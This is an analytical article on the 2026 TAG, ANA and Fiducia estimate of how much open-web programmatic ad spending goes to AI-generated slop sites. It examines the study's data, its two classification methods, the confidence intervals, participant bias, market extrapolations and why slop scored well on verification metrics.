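# AI slop in programmatic advertising: the 2026 TAG TrustNet and ANA estimate and the evidence around it

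## How programmatic advertising works and what the study calls AI slop

On 28 July 2026 the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) and the technology firm Fiducia published an estimate that 1.3% to 2.4% of programmatic ad spending on the open web goes to "AI slop" (TAG, 2026). AI slop here means low-value pages mass-produced with AI to sell ad space. Programmatic advertising is the automated buying and selling of ad space, usually through an auction that runs while a page loads. The open web means websites that sell their ad space through shared exchanges, rather than closed platforms such as Facebook or YouTube.

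TAG is an industry body that sets standards and certifies companies to reduce fraud and other crime in digital advertising. The ANA is a trade association for companies that advertise, and has more than 1,600 members. Fiducia runs the data platform that processed the records for the analysis. The three already worked together on the ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark, a quarterly dataset of real ad purchases. The slop estimate is an additional analysis of the Benchmark's data for January to March 2026.

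### From the advertiser's budget to the page

The ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), citing the research firm Jounce Media, put worldwide 2022 spending on open-web programmatic advertising at $88 billion, about 11% of all media spending.

Suppose a detergent maker has $1,000 of this money to spend. It usually hires an agency, which works through a buying platform (a demand-side platform, or DSP), software that bids for ad space on behalf of many advertisers. A website offers its ad space, or inventory, through an exchange (a supply-side platform, or SSP). When a reader opens a page, the exchange sends the buying platforms a request for bids, with the page's address, the size of the slot and some data about the reader. The platforms respond within a fraction of a second, the highest bid normally wins, and the winner's ad appears. One ad served once is an impression.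 A single impression costs so little that the trade quotes prices per thousand, as CPM (cost per mille).

Some auctions take place in open marketplaces, where anyone can buy. In a private marketplace, the exchange offers the space only to selected buyers, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. The ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) put the CPM in the first quarter of 2026 at $7.77 in private marketplaces and $3.58 in open ones.

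Each intermediary keeps part of the money. The Benchmark divides its participants into two halves by how much of their budget ends up in good impressions. In the better half, an average of $143 of every $1,000 goes to the buying platform, data and other charges on the buyer's side, $128 goes to the exchange, and $729 goes to the site. These figures exclude agency fees. They also combine websites with mobile apps and connected television, while the slop analysis covers only the open-web part of the Benchmark.

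The detergent maker may have little idea which sites received the $729. Kroll, an investigations firm that interviewed people across the industry for the 2023 study, found that each company generally has a contract only with the next one in the chain: the advertiser with the agency, the agency with the buying platform, the buying platform with the exchange, and the exchange with the site. The average participant in that study had ads on 44,000 websites, too many for its staff to read. Many of these sites belong to the long tail, the mass of small or unknown sites that each receive a little of an advertiser's spending.

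Instead of reading the pages where their ads run, advertisers rely on verification companies such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, which measure what happens to an ad after the auction. Measurability is the share of impressions the company could measure, since ad blockers, missing signals and technical limits can prevent measurement. The company also looks for invalid traffic (IVT), which is impressions that come from bots or other activity that is not a real person's visit. Viewability is the share of measured impressions that had a chance to appear on somebody's screen. An ad at the bottom of a page is not viewable if the reader never scrolls down to it, even if the reader is human and the site is legitimate.

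For the better half of the Benchmark's advertisers, these checks reduce the $729 to about $540 of the original $1,000. About $81 went to impressions that could not be measured, $93 to impressions out of view, $5 to invalid traffic and $11 to made-for-advertising sites, which the next part of this section explains. The weaker half had only $321 left, mainly because far more of its spending went to impressions that could not be measured. Invalid traffic took a very small share of spending in both halves, and Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) put it at 0.1% in the following quarter. All three measures concern the ad and the visitor, so they don't show whether the text around the ad is worth reading.

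A breakdown this fine requires log-level data, the records that each company in the chain keeps of every impression, including its time, price and campaign. The buying platform's log shows what an impression cost, and the verification company's log shows whether it was viewable. Where both logs carry a common identifier, an analyst can match the two records for each impression. TAG TrustNet, a service that TAG launched with Fiducia, does this matching for the Benchmark. Getting the logs is difficult, and 46 of the 67 ANA members that wanted to take part in the 2023 study dropped out because they could not overcome the legal and other obstacles. By early 2026 the Benchmark had 66 active contributors with combined spending of $160 million, but these are still only companies that volunteered and were able to get their data.

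The Benchmark also uses the matched records to calculate TrueCPM, the total cost per thousand "true" impressions, which are those that are fraud-free, measurable, viewable and not on a made-for-advertising site. At the better half's average CPM of $5.45, the detergent maker's $1,000 buys about 183,000 impressions, and a TrueCPM of $7.46 implies that about 134,000 of them are true. The weaker half had a CPM of $7.40 and a TrueCPM of $19.04, so the same sum buys about 135,000 impressions, of which about 53,000 are true. The ANA concluded from this that buying for quality lowers prices. In Fiducia's figures for the next quarter, the better half paid a higher CPM than the weaker half ($7.90 against $6.55) but still had the lower TrueCPM, so its advantage in cost per true impression seems more reliable than its advantage in CPM.

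### Made-for-advertising sites

A made-for-advertising (MFA) site is built to profit from this system. *Agency Guidance for Evaluating MFA Websites*, from the 4A's, the trade association of American ad agencies, describes the business as arbitrage, in which the owner buys visitors and sells ad space for more than the visitors cost. The visitors come from clickbait ads on social networks, in the "recommended" boxes under news articles and on the pages of reputable publishers. Adalytics' *Using network analysis to identify related websites* describes suspected MFA sites, some of which got more than 90% of their traffic from such sponsored links. It also reproduces ads that cnn.com ran for two suspected MFA sites.

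Suppose, for illustration, that a site owner pays 3 cents for each click that brings in a visitor and earns a fifth of a cent per ad impression, which is a CPM of $2. An ordinary article with five ads earns 1 cent per visitor, so the owner loses 2 cents. If the owner spreads the same article over a ten-page slideshow with five ads on each page, a visitor who clicks to the end brings in 10 cents, and the owner keeps 7. Ads that reload every few seconds have a similar effect without requiring the visitor to click through pages.

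Most of the traits the trade uses to recognise these sites follow from that sum. In September 2023 four associations of advertisers and agencies agreed on a description, set out in the ANA's *Leading Trade Groups Define “Made For Advertising” Websites* (2023). A made-for-advertising (MFA) site usually shows some combination of a high ratio of ads to content (over 30% on desktop, at least twice the internet average), rapidly refreshing ads, heavy dependence on paid traffic, generic or recycled articles, and a poor, templated design. No single trait is enough to identify an MFA site, and the 4A's advises agencies to use several together.

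MFA sites also tend to do well on the verification companies' measures. Their owners buy visits from real people, which keeps invalid traffic low, and place ads where visitors will see them. The 4A's calls such scores "vanity KPIs" (key performance indicators) and cites research in which MFA sites had a higher cost per sale or other outcome than the internet average.

Few advertisers knew how much they were spending on these sites until the ANA's 2023 study, which examined $123 million of spending by 21 advertisers between September 2022 and January 2023. DeepSee, a firm that classifies websites for the ad industry, supplied a list of 4,500 known MFA sites, and the project team compared it with the domains in the buying platforms' records. MFA sites accounted for 21% of impressions and 15% of spending. Private marketplaces gave only modest protection, with 14% of their spending going to MFA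 sites, compared with 19% in the open marketplace. All the advertisers had some exposure, and Reed Smith gives the range as 0.13% to 42%. The ANA multiplied 15% by the $88 billion world market to estimate possible savings of $13 billion, but 21 companies whose own shares differed so widely are a weak basis for a worldwide estimate.

After that, the measured share dropped steeply. The ANA reported a median of 0.8% of spending in the second quarter of 2025, down from 15% two years before, and Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* gives 2.3% for the quarter in between. The Benchmark report for early 2026 puts MFA at 0.4% to 0.6% throughout 2025. This doesn't match the figures published at the time for the first half of the year, but the decline is clear.

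It is harder to say how much MFA sites' share of spending fell. The 15% figure from 2023 was a share of all spending in the study, whereas the 0.8% figure is the median advertiser's share, which can stay low even if a few companies spend heavily on these sites. Digiday reports shares of up to 28.7% for some companies in the same quarter. The companies in the Benchmark have also made an effort to see where their ads run, and such companies are more likely than others to block MFA sites. Pixalate (2025), a vendor of fraud-detection tools with its own method of identifying MFA sites, estimated that they received 10% of global open programmatic web spending in the second quarter of 2025, or about $716 million. The gap between 10% and less than 1% is too large to be noise. Pixalate and the ANA studied different advertisers and very probably used different lists of sites. The Benchmark's low figures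 are best read as a description of its participants, and the same caution applies to any estimate based on the same data, including the one for AI slop.

In the first quarter of 2026, the Benchmark's MFA share rose to 1.1%, and the ANA named AI slop as a growing subtype of MFA. The number of contributing advertisers nearly doubled that quarter, from 35 to 66, so part of the rise may come from new contributors who buy ads less carefully.

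### What counts as AI slop

In everyday speech, "slop" covers almost any careless AI output, from strange pictures on Facebook to library e-books by authors who do not exist. The programmer Simon Willison helped to popularise the word in 2024, and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made it word of the year for 2025, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The study defines AI slop more narrowly, as low-value, mass-produced content that comes primarily from AI, exists to earn money, and has little or no human input, originality or value to an audience. This definition came from consultations with vendors that assess the quality of ad inventory, and TAG describes it as an emerging consensus among them.

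The study judges slop by the quality of the content, so the use of AI does not by itself make a page slop. TAG reports that no vendor equated slop with AI-generated content, and the study excludes several kinds of material in which AI produces much or nearly all of the content. It excludes automatic summaries of data, such as box scores and recaps of company earnings, and articles that a writer produced with AI support, provided that a human edited them and added an original perspective. It also excludes high-quality products that consist of AI output by design (TAG's example is Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters), aggregators that are open about their use of AI, and tools such as graphic-design software and organisers.

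Heavy use of AI is necessary for a page to count as slop, but not sufficient. A program can produce thousands of box scores without human involvement, so they are mass-produced with little human input, but they aren't slop because they are useful to readers who want to know who won. A content farm where underpaid people rewrite each other's articles produces little of value, but its pages aren't slop either because AI isn't the main author. The farm may well qualify as an MFA site, though.

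The definition does not specify how much editing counts as more than "little" human input, so a recipe site that publishes AI drafts after an editor corrects the oven temperatures could be classified either way. Outsiders also cannot see the editing. One vendor described slop as "content that cannot demonstrate what the human author contributed", which puts the burden of proof on the site. A blogger who writes generic advice by hand could have trouble meeting it. Any percentage based on such a definition depends on where a classifier draws the line, and companies that count AI-written pages do not all draw it in the same place.

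The MFA label mostly describes how a site gets its visitors and how many ads it shows them, while "slop" describes how the owner makes the pages. Julie Weitzner, who heads the ANA's media practice, told the trade magazine Adweek that slop is more about "reducing cost and speed of content production". *AI Slop Is Fooling Advertisers' Verification Tools* (Ostwal, 2026) also quotes her calling such content "made for arbitrage". An MFA owner's two main costs are visitors and articles, and AI makes the articles very cheap. This helps explain why most of the slop in the study was on MFA sites, though some was not, so slop is not quite a subtype of MFA.

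Scott Cunningham of Cunningham.tech Consulting conducted the analysis and wrote the report. He used two sets of classifications to identify AI slop, which produced the two ends of the range. DeepSee, whose list of MFA sites was used in the 2023 study, classified whole domains. Mobian evaluated individual pages as they appear on screen. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *ANA report shows 99% of programmatic ads run in low-risk environments*, Mobian is a contextual AI firm that helped develop the Benchmark's brand-safety measures.

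## How the study measured the share of spending

AI slop accounted for 2.4% of spending under DeepSee's labels and 1.3% under Mobian's, although Cunningham applied both to the same dataset. The figures for both methods come from TAG's press release, which condenses a longer report, but they are detailed enough to reconstruct most of the calculation and find its weak points.

### The spending data

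In the first quarter of 2026, 86 advertisers in the Benchmark had asked their suppliers for log-level data, and the 66 that could contribute it bought 20.9 billion impressions for $160 million, according to ANA. Of that spending, 47.5% went to connected television and 42.3%, or about $68 million, went to websites, which is the only part relevant to the slop analysis.

DeepSee's labels covered $33.97 million of the spending, about half, and Mobian's evaluation covered $14.84 million, a little over a fifth. TAG calls the larger sum "matched" spending, which presumably means that Fiducia could match the records for each impression. The press release does not explain why the rest was not covered, or why Mobian covered so much less than DeepSee.

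The missing half of the spending may differ from the half that stayed in. Impressions that the verification companies could not measure accounted for 21.4% of spending among the weaker half of the Benchmark's advertisers and 8.1% among the better half, so gaps in the data seem to be more common where buying is careless. If failed matches follow the same pattern, the matched spending comes disproportionately from careful buyers, and slop's share of the full $68 million would be higher than DeepSee's figure. This is a guess, but anyone with the records could test it.

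One clear advantage of the data is that they weight each page by how much advertisers paid to appear on it, whereas a count of AI-written pages treats a page with a million visitors the same as a page with none. PPC Land (2026) points out that earlier claims about the scale of slop in programmatic advertising rested on vendors' estimates and case studies.

### Labelling domains and evaluating pages

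DeepSee's method is the simpler of the two. Each impression record includes the domain where the ad ran, and DeepSee labels each domain as slop or not. The analyst then adds up the spending on slop domains and divides it by the $33.97 million total. A result of 2.4% means about $815,000 went to slop domains. TAG counts 11,552 slop domains. If the 2.4% covers these same domains, they received an average of about $71 each from the 66 advertisers over three months.

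The method labels every matched dollar, so it has no sampling error. All the uncertainty about the matched spending comes from the labels, each of which covers a whole domain. If a local newspaper fills a recipe section with unedited AI text but has reporters write everything else, DeepSee has to count either all the newspaper's advertising as slop or none of it. Labeling the whole domain causes little error on a site with a single template and thousands of interchangeable articles, and examining the whole domain may reveal mass production that no single page would.

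Mobian looked at single pages instead of whole domains. ANA's Benchmark report for the third quarter of 2025 describes Mobian's brand-safety system, which combines text, images, video and audio to rate features such as risk, sentiment, tone and theme. Mobian trains its models on examples labelled by people and on data about past performance on media platforms. Identifying slop is different from judging brand safety, because a page of AI-written packing tips can be inoffensive and still have no originality or human input. The press release doesn't include the criteria Mobian used to identify slop, or those DeepSee used for its domains.

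Mobian's evaluation covered spending spread over 233 million URLs and 4.45 billion impressions. The average URL had about 19 impressions and brought in a little over 6 cents before fees. TAG reports more than 30,000 page-level evaluations, about one for every 7,800 URLs. Mobian probably evaluated a sample, which Cunningham then used to estimate the share for the whole $14.84 million. The confidence interval supports this reading, since a full count would not need one. People then checked the pages the system had flagged as slop.

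This method gave 1.3%, or about $193,000, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.98% to 1.56% (about $145,000 to $232,000). By either method, the study observed less than $1 million in slop spending.

### What the 99% interval covers

A 99% confidence interval describes the uncertainty from sampling. If Mobian drew many samples in the same way and Cunningham calculated an interval from each, about 99% of the intervals would contain the share that Mobian's procedure would find by checking every page.

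For a simple random sample of n independent pages with a slop share of p, the margin of error is usually calculated as 2.576 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With a share of 1.3% and 30,000 pages, the margin is 0.17 percentage points, which would give an interval of roughly 1.13% to 1.47%. TAG's interval is wider, with a midpoint of 1.27%, which rounds to 1.3%, and a margin of 0.29 points. Solving the formula for n with these values gives about 9,900, so the 30,000 evaluations were only as informative as about 9,900 independent pages.

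Two common features of samples could have this effect, though TAG's press release doesn't show whether either did. One is weighting. Because the study estimates a share of money, pages that attracted more spending have to count for more, so the result depends heavily on those pages. If a tenth of the sampled pages each carried ten times as much spending as each of the others, a sample of 30,000 pages would be about as precise as one of 9,900 equally weighted pages.

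Clustering by site is another candidate. Pages from one site tend to be alike, so the tenth page from a content farm adds little information beyond the first nine. In the extreme case, where every site is either all slop or free of it, a sample of three pages from each of 10,000 sites would have 30,000 pages but only 10,000 independent pieces of information.

The extra width counts in the study's favour because it reflects weighting and clustering. The simple formula ignores both and would have given a narrower interval that looked more impressive but was wrong.

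However carefully Cunningham calculated it, the interval leaves out mistakes in classification. Let s be the proportion of true slop that a classifier catches, and f the proportion of other material that it wrongly flags. If the true share is t, the measured share is

s × t + f × (1 − t).

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of this sum but doesn't bring the sum any closer to t. With 30 million evaluations, the interval would be tiny, but the result could still be off by half.

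Mobian's human checks address the second term. If people correctly reject every page that the system flagged by mistake, f falls to zero and the measured share becomes s × t. That assumption is optimistic because the checkers can't see how much editing went into a page either. Even perfect checking of flagged pages would miss slop that the system never flagged. If the system catches 80% of slop, a measured 1.3% means a true share of about 1.6%. If it catches half, the true share is 2.6%, which is above the top of the study's range.

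Measuring how much slop was missed would require people to read a random sample of the unflagged pages. If they read 1,000 and found no slop, they could be 95% confident that slop made up no more than about 0.3% of unflagged pages. If they found ten slop pages, the estimated share of spending would rise by about one percentage point, to 2.3%, assuming every page carries the same amount of spending. TAG mentions human verification only of flagged pages. Published error rates for AI-text detectors alone could not show how much slop was missed, because slop must also be low in value, which those detectors don't judge.

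### Why the two figures differ

TAG describes the two methods' findings as consistent and calls 1.3% the lower bound and 2.4% the upper bound. The estimates are of the same order of magnitude, and slop could take a tenth of these advertisers' web spending only if both classifiers miss most of it. But DeepSee's 2.4% is nearly double Mobian's 1.3% and lies far outside Mobian's interval, so sampling error in Mobian's estimate cannot explain the difference.

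The study's range of 1.3% to 2.4% consists of two single estimates, each from a different procedure. It is not a confidence interval, which would come from one procedure and express how much its result would vary from sample to sample. The range therefore doesn't give the probability that the true share lies between the two figures. The true share could be below 1.3% if Mobian's checkers were too quick to call a page slop, or above 2.4% if both firms missed a lot of it.

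False alarms could account for the whole difference. Suppose the true share is 1.3% and DeepSee catches all of it, but also wrongly flags domains that receive 1.1% of the remaining spending. The measured share would then be 2.4%. When slop is this rare, a classifier that is right about 98.9% of legitimate spending can still wrongly flag almost as much spending as it correctly flags. TAG mentions no human check of DeepSee's labels.

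Missed slop could explain the gap just as well. If 2.4% is correct and Mobian's system catches only 54% of slop, it would measure a share of 1.3%. The results could also differ because DeepSee classifies whole domains and Mobian classifies pages. DeepSee's share would be higher where it counts the decent pages on a slop domain, and lower where a respectable domain hosts slop pages that only Mobian would find.

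The methods also covered different amounts of money. If Mobian's $14.84 million was part of DeepSee's $33.97 million, and the two firms would have classified every page the same way, the remaining $19.13 million would have to contain about $622,000 of slop. That is 3.3%, two and a half times the share in Mobian's part. This is possible if a disproportionate amount of Mobian's part was spent on well-known sites, but nothing in the press release indicates that it was.

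TAG calls slop's share of spending "on par" with the 1.1% that went to made-for-advertising (MFA) sites in the same quarter, and it also reports that 88% of slop inventory was MFA. These figures are hard to reconcile at the upper estimate of slop's share, 2.4%. Slop on MFA sites alone would then have taken 88% of 2.4%, or 2.1%, which is nearly twice the share that went to all MFA sites.

The likely explanation is that the percentages have different bases. The 1.1% comes from the Benchmark's breakdown of all spending, including connected television, which has essentially no MFA sites. That breakdown also subtracts fees and other losses before it counts MFA spending, so it leaves out part of what advertisers paid for ads on those sites. If all the MFA spending was on websites, 1.1% of the total equals about 2.6% of web spending, which is large enough to include the overlap. PPC Land's summary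 suggests that the 88% may instead be a share of slop domains, in which case it is little help in measuring spending. Either way, "on par" compares a share of web spending with a share of a much larger total. On a common base, MFA sites probably took more money than slop did, as expected if most slop is a kind of MFA.

### From the sample to the market

Mike Zaneis, TAG's chief executive, told Adweek that "there could be billions of dollars at stake" in slop. Ostwal notes in the article that Zaneis did not share how TAG had arrived at that figure. The version that TAG (2026) quotes in its July newsletter also includes his caution that TAG has not yet estimated actual spending on the sites it identified.

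For scale, Ostwal cites a projection from the research firm EMARKETER of $40.78 billion for US programmatic display advertising in 2026. The study's two shares, 1.3% and 2.4%, would be $530 million and $979 million of that total, both under $1 billion. For the amount to reach $2 billion, the minimum needed to call it "billions", the market would have to be worth $83 billion at 2.4% or $154 billion at 1.3%.

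The $40.78 billion that Ostwal describes as total US programmatic display spending cannot be the total. Wurmser (2026), in the EMARKETER report *Programmatic Advertising Forecast and Trends H1 2026*, puts US programmatic spending above $200 billion for the year. Much of that money goes to social platforms. Bourne (2026), in *US Programmatic Advertising Forecast and Ad Tech Trends H2 2026*, reports that automated direct deals make up 76.3% of programmatic spending, but 50.4% when social media is excluded.

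The best candidate for the smaller figure is EMARKETER's (2026) forecast for display ads sold on independent exchanges outside the walled gardens, the closed systems of companies such as Meta and Google. This category is close to the open web as the study uses the term, but the match is imperfect. The forecast seems to include connected television, because EMARKETER (2026) gives third-party television space as an example of programmatic display in a companion series. The companion series also counts some open-web ads, those that advertisers buy through a closed system and target mainly with its owner's data. The $40.78 billion therefore probably includes television spending that cannot go to slop pages and omits some web spending that can.

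ANA's report for the third quarter of 2025 estimates the global open-web market at $123 billion in 2025. ANA started with the advisory firm Madison and Wall's estimate of $52 billion for the United States in 2024, doubled it to $104 billion to approximate the world market, and added about 18% for a year's growth. The doubling is a rule of thumb. The total covers mobile apps, connected television, digital audio and outdoor screens as well as websites.

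The table applies the study's two shares to these totals and to the $88 billion that the ANA's 2023 study used for the world market in 2022. Two rows count only 42.3% of a total, the web's share of spending in the Benchmark. The web's actual share of either market may be quite different.

| Spending base | Amount | Slop at 1.3% | Slop at 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US figure cited by Ostwal, 2026 | $40.78 billion | $0.53 billion | $0.98 billion |
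| The same, web part only | $17 billion | $0.22 billion | $0.41 billion |
| World estimate by ANA, 2025 | $123 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.0 billion |
| The same, web part only | $52 billion | $0.68 billion | $1.2 billion |
| World estimate in the 2023 study, for 2022 | $88 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

Estimated spending on AI slop reaches billions of dollars only when calculated from a worldwide total. With ANA's current total, it also requires applying a share measured on web pages to television, audio and outdoor advertising. An estimate of a few hundred million dollars a year in the United States, and perhaps a billion worldwide, is easier to defend. These amounts are what advertisers paid, before intermediaries deducted their fees.

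The share may also have risen since the study period, January to March 2026. A chart in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows monthly ad requests to AI slop pages rising from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. (GEO, or generative engine optimization, means designing pages so that AI chatbots will cite them.) An ad request is only an offer of space, which may go unsold, and a site can generate more requests by adding ad slots to a page. The chart is therefore weak evidence about spending, but growth this large makes it risky to apply the study's estimate to all of 2026.

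### Who took part

All these multiplications assume that the Benchmark's advertisers buy roughly as the rest of the market does. The main problem is that these advertisers were not chosen at random. At an annual rate, the $33.97 million of matched spending is only about a third of 1% of the $40.78 billion US figure, but a random sample of that size could be very informative.

The 66 contributors are companies that chose to join a programme for finding waste in their own advertising. ANA (2026) describes the data as coming from "leading advertisers and platforms". In late 2025 participation cost at least $12,000 a year, which is a lot for a small business but little for a company with a large media budget. The contributors spent an average of $2.4 million each in the quarter. Not all participants are corporate giants. Those who praise the programme in ANA's material include the marketing chief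 of Chattanooga Tourism as well as a consultant at Dell Technologies. Still, a shop that spends $500 a month on web ads is very unlikely to be among the contributors.

Joining also changes how a company buys, because participants can see which sites received their money and get daily feedback on the results. An unnamed mattress company reports in the same material that the programme helped it reduce its exposure to MFA sites. Since most slop in the study was on MFA sites, such a company would also have cut much of its slop. All this suggests that the market as a whole has a higher share of slop than the study found. Pixalate's far higher estimate for MFA sites supports this conclusion, though it may partly reflect different definitions.

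Some bias could also run in the other direction. A company might join because it already suspects its advertising is going to bad sites, and the quarter's many new contributors had had little time to act on what they learned. I think these effects are smaller than the first one, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

Mobian's interval reflects the uncertainty from sampling pages but not from the choice of advertisers. The share could be considerably different for another 66 companies, since individual advertisers' exposure ranged from 0.11% to 13.84%. An advertiser at the top of that range with 5% of the spending would add 0.7 percentage points to the overall share, more than the full width of the interval.

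### Who did the measuring

DeepSee, Mobian and Fiducia all sell services in this market, so all three stand to gain if advertisers believe that slop is common and that ordinary verification misses it. Fiducia presents the Benchmark as a first step, after which a company can buy an enterprise licence to work with its own data. It advertises productivity gains of "well over 20 percent". DeepSee and Mobian were already suppliers to the Benchmark.

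The results may still be right. Companies that classify websites every day are among the few able to do this work at scale, and someone trying to cause alarm would probably have reported larger shares than 1.3% and 2.4%. But the companies' interest in the results is a reason to want evidence that an outsider could check, such as the list of domains or a sample of pages with their labels.

Using two methods offers some protection because if one firm had an eccentric rule or a faulty model, its result would probably have differed widely from the other's and warned readers. But it doesn't protect against bias from an interest that both firms share. Both worked from a definition that came out of consultations with vendors, and a definition that is too broad would raise both figures.

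If TAG published how much of the same spending both methods flagged, the overlap could be used to estimate the total share of slop, including slop that both missed. Ecologists use this approach to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that, on the same spending, DeepSee flagged 2.4%, Mobian flagged 1.3%, and both flagged 1.0%. Mobian would have caught 1.0 out of 2.4, or 42%, of the slop that DeepSee found. If it caught the same proportion of all slop, the true share would be 1.3% divided by 0.42, or about 3.1%. With an overlap of 1.2%, the estimate would be 2.6%.

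The calculation assumes that neither firm labels anything as slop that isn't, and that each firm is no more likely to miss slop the other missed than slop the other caught. The second assumption is doubtful because a well-disguised site could fool both firms, which would make the estimate too low. If the overlap between the firms' findings were very small, the calculation would give a very large share of slop, but the more likely explanation would be that DeepSee and Mobian define slop differently.

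## Why AI slop scored well on the usual quality measures

Whatever share of spending it took, the slop in the study scored slightly better than other web pages on the measures advertisers use to avoid bad ad space. TAG compared it with what it calls "clean" inventory:

| Measure | AI slop | Clean inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Viewability | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Graded premium, after accounting for measurability | more than 70% | not given |
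| TrueCPM | $7.08 | $6.15 |

On slop pages, 0.05% of impressions were invalid and 77.2% of measured impressions were viewable, compared with 0.32% and 74.9% on clean pages. A thousand good impressions cost 93 cents (15%) more on slop pages. The 4A's had already warned agencies about the same pattern on made-for-advertising (MFA) sites, though TAG calls the scores surprising. Of the slop, 88% was also MFA.

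### What each measure tests

The Media Rating Council, which accredits companies that measure advertising, divides invalid traffic into two kinds. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* explains that general invalid traffic is what routine filters can catch, such as visits from known data centres or from crawlers that identify themselves. Sophisticated invalid traffic, which includes bots that pose as ordinary users, takes more analysis to find. Slop sites that buy visits from real people, as MFA sites do, can have very little of either kind.

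A low rate of invalid traffic may mean that the detector missed some bots. Adalytics checked how a tool that Integral Ad Science provides to publishers had labelled visits by bots that crawl the web for harmless purposes such as research and security. In this sample, the tool labelled 17% of visits by openly declared bots and 77% of visits by undeclared ones as valid human traffic. If the detectors behind TAG's figures also missed 77% of invalid traffic, the true rates would be about 0.2% for slop and 1.4% for clean pages. Slop would still have the lower rate unless its bots were much harder to detect than those on clean pages.

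Clean inventory may have more invalid traffic partly because it includes famous sites. Adalytics found ads being served to data-centre bots on sites including those of The Wall Street Journal, Reuters and The Washington Post. An unknown site about hairstyles probably attracts fewer crawlers, so its low rate of invalid traffic may simply reflect its obscurity.

Viewability depends on how much of an ad is on screen and for how long. Under the Media Rating Council's standard, a display ad is normally viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one continuous second, or two seconds for a video ad. The visitor doesn't have to look at the ad. Measurability has even less to do with the page's content.

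TAG does not explain what qualified an impression as "premium". It also gives no premium rate for clean inventory, so the 70% figure is not evidence that slop did better. If the grade only requires an impression to be measurable, viewable and free of invalid traffic, clean pages could have scored as high as 74.7%.

None of these measures tests the writing, so a page of invented travel advice can score as well as original reporting if real people visit it and the ads stay on screen.

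### How page design raises the scores

In Digiday's *WTF is AI slop doing to warp media metrics?*, Iesha White of the Check My Ads Institute, an advertising watchdog, says slop sites typically have too many ad slots, refresh them constantly, and keep "sticky" video players in the corner of the screen, where they get excellent viewability.

A sticky video player can raise a page's viewability even when the reader sees no more of the article. For example, suppose an article has five ads spread down the page, and a reader who leaves halfway has had three of them on screen, so viewability is 60%. If the owner adds a video player that stays in the corner and loads a new ad every 30 seconds, a reader who stays for two minutes generates four more impressions, all of them viewable. Seven of the nine impressions are then viewable, or 78%.

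Slideshows have a similar effect, because each slide is short and its ads can appear without scrolling. Mediaweek's *Inside AutoBait* describes one network of AI sites whose pages sometimes had dozens of slides, with several ad placements that refreshed every few seconds. Each new ad loads into a slot that is already on screen and stays there long enough to meet the viewability standard.

Once an owner has a template in which the ads load properly and stay in view, they can reuse it for thousands of other articles at little extra cost. PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time* gives much the same explanation, adding that owners avoid bot traffic because their income depends on passing verification. This is PPC Land's reasoning, not a finding of the study. TAG put the templated-site rate for slop at 30%, so shared templates may explain only some of the good scores.

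### Whether slop cost more or wasted more

TrueCPM is total spending divided by the number of true impressions, times 1,000, which equals the ordinary CPM divided by the share of impressions that are true. In an example from Fiducia's *TrueKPI framework*, an advertiser spends $50,000 at a CPM of $5.00, which buys 10 million impressions. If 7 million meet the quality requirements, the TrueCPM is $7.14.

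A TrueCPM 15% higher, at $8.21, could have two causes. The site could charge a CPM of $5.75 while 70% of impressions are still true, or the CPM could stay at $5.00 while the true share falls to 61%. TrueCPM alone doesn't distinguish a higher price from more waste.

TAG's press release does not give slop's ordinary CPM, but its other figures allow an estimate. Multiplying TrueCPM by the share of impressions that are valid and by the share that are viewable gives:

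- AI slop: $7.08 × 0.9995 × 0.772 = $5.46
- Clean inventory: $6.15 × 0.9968 × 0.749 = $4.59

These would be the CPMs if every impression were measurable. Lower measurability would reduce both CPMs, but slop's would still be 19% higher if measurability was the same for both groups. The gap in CPM is wider than the gap in TrueCPM because slop wasted slightly fewer impressions.

Advertisers most likely did pay a higher price for slop. Waste alone could explain the difference only if slop was much harder to measure. For example, the two CPMs would be about equal if measurability was 95% on clean pages and 80% on slop pages. The premium grade makes such a gap unlikely. If "premium" means measurable, viewable and valid, more than 70% of slop impressions were true, so slop's CPM was at least 70% of $7.08, or $4.96. Clean inventory's CPM was at most $4.59. TAG also lists "higher CPMs" among the features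 that make slop look attractive on its download page for the report.

TAG attributes the higher price to slop's high scores. But better scores reduce TrueCPM at a given CPM, so this explanation works only if buyers bid more for space that scores well. Some probably do, but slop was only 3% more viewable than clean inventory, which would hardly justify a 19% higher price. The mix of ad formats is another possible cause. Video ads usually cost more than banners, so a site with a video player on every page could have a high average CPM even if each ad sold at the normal rate for its format. TAG's press release doesn't break the prices down by format, device or country.

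The TrueCPM gap between slop and clean inventory could also depend on the type of average used, which TAG doesn't specify. ANA's Benchmark report for the same quarter gives an overall CPM of $4.42 and describes nearly the same figure as a median. Dividing the quarter's $160 million by its 20.9 billion impressions gives a pooled average of $7.66. The difference between the two is more than three times the 93-cent gap between slop and clean inventory. If TAG used a pooled average, one big advertiser with expensive campaigns on a few slop sites could account for much of that gap.

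### Whether the $7.08 includes MFA sites

The Benchmark doesn't count impressions on MFA sites as true, so the 88% of slop that was also MFA has no true impressions and cannot have a TrueCPM.

Cunningham may have dropped the MFA condition, in which case the $7.08 covers all the slop. Fiducia's documents make this plausible. By default, its framework requires only that an impression have matched records and be valid, measurable and viewable. Excluding MFA sites is optional, as is excluding ad space that has passed through unnecessary resellers. Fiducia's *ANA Industry Benchmark Glossary of Key Terms* defines a true impression without mentioning MFA, and Fiducia did the same when it presented the Benchmark for the first quarter of 2025. TAG also reports the $7.08 right after the viewability and invalid-traffic rates for slop as a whole.

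The $7.08 could instead apply only to the 12% of slop outside MFA. TAG says that Fiducia processed the data with the Benchmark methodology, and that this 12% specifically cost more per verified impression than clean supply. The price finding would then be based on very little spending, about $98,000 under DeepSee's labels and $23,000 under Mobian's if the 12% is a share of spending.

Cunningham could also conceivably have divided the spending on all slop by the true impressions on only the non-MFA part. With 12% of impressions outside MFA, slop's ordinary CPM would then have been at most 66 cents, which contradicts TAG's reference to higher CPMs.

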